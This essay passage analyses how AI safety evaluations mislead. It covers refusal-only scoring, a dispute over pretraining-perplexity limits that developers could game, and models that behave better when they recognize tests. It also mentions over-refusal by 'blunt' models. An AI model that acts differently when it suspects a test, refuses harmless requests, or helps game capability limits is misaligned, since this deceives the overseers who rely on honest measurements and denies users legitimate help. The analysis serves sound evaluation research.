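If safety means avoiding unsafe replies, the careful version is as safe as the blunt one and answers far more harmless requests, so it dominates the blunt version. Compared with the original, it gains 18 points of safety and loses 2 points of helpfulness. If the test counts only refusals, the careful version scores 60 for safety, the same as the original, which therefore dominates it. The estimated frontier then has only the original and the blunt version, and improving safety appears to require losing 23 points of helpfulness.

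Optimization makes this worse, since a developer who trains for refusals will produce more models like the blunt one and discard attempts that resemble the careful one. Adding more harmful requests to the test won't help, because the same scoring rule applies to all of them.

The tradeoff is hidden instead if the only measure of capability is something like a mathematics test, which can't detect refusals. The blunt version then appears to gain safety without losing capability. Researchers can check for both problems by sorting responses as Al Hasan and Biswas did, and by including harmless requests that look dangerous.

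### The dispute over perplexity

Developers normally want high capability scores, but a limit on capability would give them a reason to want low ones. This possibility became a subject of dispute in late 2026.

On November 22, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the word fragment that really came next at position $t$, then over $T$ positions

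$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

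Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes them in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

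His first objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and behave well. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
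| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Pretraining loss would also be a poor capability axis for a safety frontier, because developers measure it before most safety training, so it can't reflect any capability that the training removes.

Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. A developer could make it look worse by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, or letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. These changes need not weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by making it worse. But lowering a broad capability score would require selling a worse product or lying about the results, which auditors could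 detect more easily.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never wrote the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would assign Z zero probability and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Auditors would spot that trick immediately, and they could look for subtler ones by reading the training code and data or by briefly training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases would remain unclear, such as when a developer has real technical reasons to stop training models to predict one token at a time.

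Larsen and colleagues still favored the proposal, though less than some alternatives. They expected auditors to notice the worst gaming and thought developers could improve the standard over time. They also thought a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for comparing companies. Comparisons are difficult without one. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on the data and on how each model divides text into tokens, and that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

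Kaplan's first objection is stronger because he supports it with data, whereas no company has yet had a perplexity limit to game. But his second is also convincing. A developer can easily make a strong model's loss look bad, but it is much harder to make a weak model predict unseen text well. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is strong, while a high loss is poor evidence that it is weak. This makes a limit hard to enforce, because a high loss is what would show that a model complies. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

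### Models that recognize tests

Kaplan's third objection was that limiting only pretraining would push developers toward more intensive reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. In support, he published the results of an automated audit of four Claude models that had entered the later stage of training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behavior:

| Model | Misalignment score |
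|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with larger, stronger pretraining behaved better, which would suggest that safety and capability rise together. But 机器之心 reports that Kaplan called the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for evaluation awareness. It may have behaved better because it was more likely to recognize that it was being tested.

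This kind of recognition can create a false pattern across models. Let $h$ be a model's harmful score in real use, $h_t$ its harmful score on requests that it recognizes as tests, and $q$ the share of test requests that it recognizes. The measured harmful score is then

$$h_{\text{measured}} = (1-q)\,h + q\,h_t.$$

Suppose three models all give harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests in real use, but to only 1% of those they recognize as tests. If the weakest model recognizes 20% of the test requests, the middle one 50% and the strongest 80%, their measured rates of harmful answers will be 8.2%, 5.5% and 2.8%. The strongest model will look about three times as safe as the weakest, although they are equally harmful in real use. If stronger models were actually more harmful in real use, this effect could hide the tradeoff completely.

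Kaplan's results don't show how much of the improvement came from models recognizing the test, because they cover only four models and a model can recognize a test without behaving differently. Four models from one company also aren't enough to show whether recognition generally increases with capability.

Adding more test requests of the same kind leaves $q$ unchanged, so it doesn't reduce this error. A developer could compare a model's behavior on the requests it recognized as tests with its behavior on the rest, but the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, the obviously artificial requests might also be the most extreme, and a model would refuse those anyway. A fairer comparison uses two versions of each request, one that looks like a test and one rewritten to look like real use. The developer can also check the results against a sample of real conversations.

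Finding out which requests a model recognized as tests is harder. The obvious way is to read its chain of thought, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and this method may be getting less reliable. According to 机器之心, Kaplan acknowledged that OpenAI had reported some decline in the readability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning when asked to.

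### Directions and checks

This table lists the usual direction of each error, assuming that the developer is comparing safer configurations with less safe ones.

| Mechanism | Effect on the apparent cost of safety | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Training against a flawed reward model or judge | Hides it, because measured safety is too high | Have people or an unrelated judge grade responses at several strengths of training |
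| Revising safer versions repeatedly against one test | Hides it, because scores can rise on both axes | Use fresh questions for both axes, and count every version tried |
| Tuning the safety method more than its baseline | Hides it | Give both the same number of tries |
| Tuning the original model more than the safer version | Exaggerates it | Give both the same number of tries |
| Evaluating a router by predicted scores | Either, though the router usually looks too good | Run the router on new requests and grade its answers |
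| Counting only refusals as safe, with helpfulness as capability | Exaggerates it | Count safe replies separately from refusals |
| Measuring capability with a test that gives models little to refuse | Hides it | Add harmless requests that look dangerous |
| Using pretraining loss as the capability axis | Hides it, because loss is measured before most safety training | Test the finished model |
| Recognizing tests, if more capable models do so more often | Exaggerates or hides it, depending on whether the safer configurations are less or more capable; across models, hides a tradeoff | Compare test-like and realistic versions of the same requests, and sample real use |
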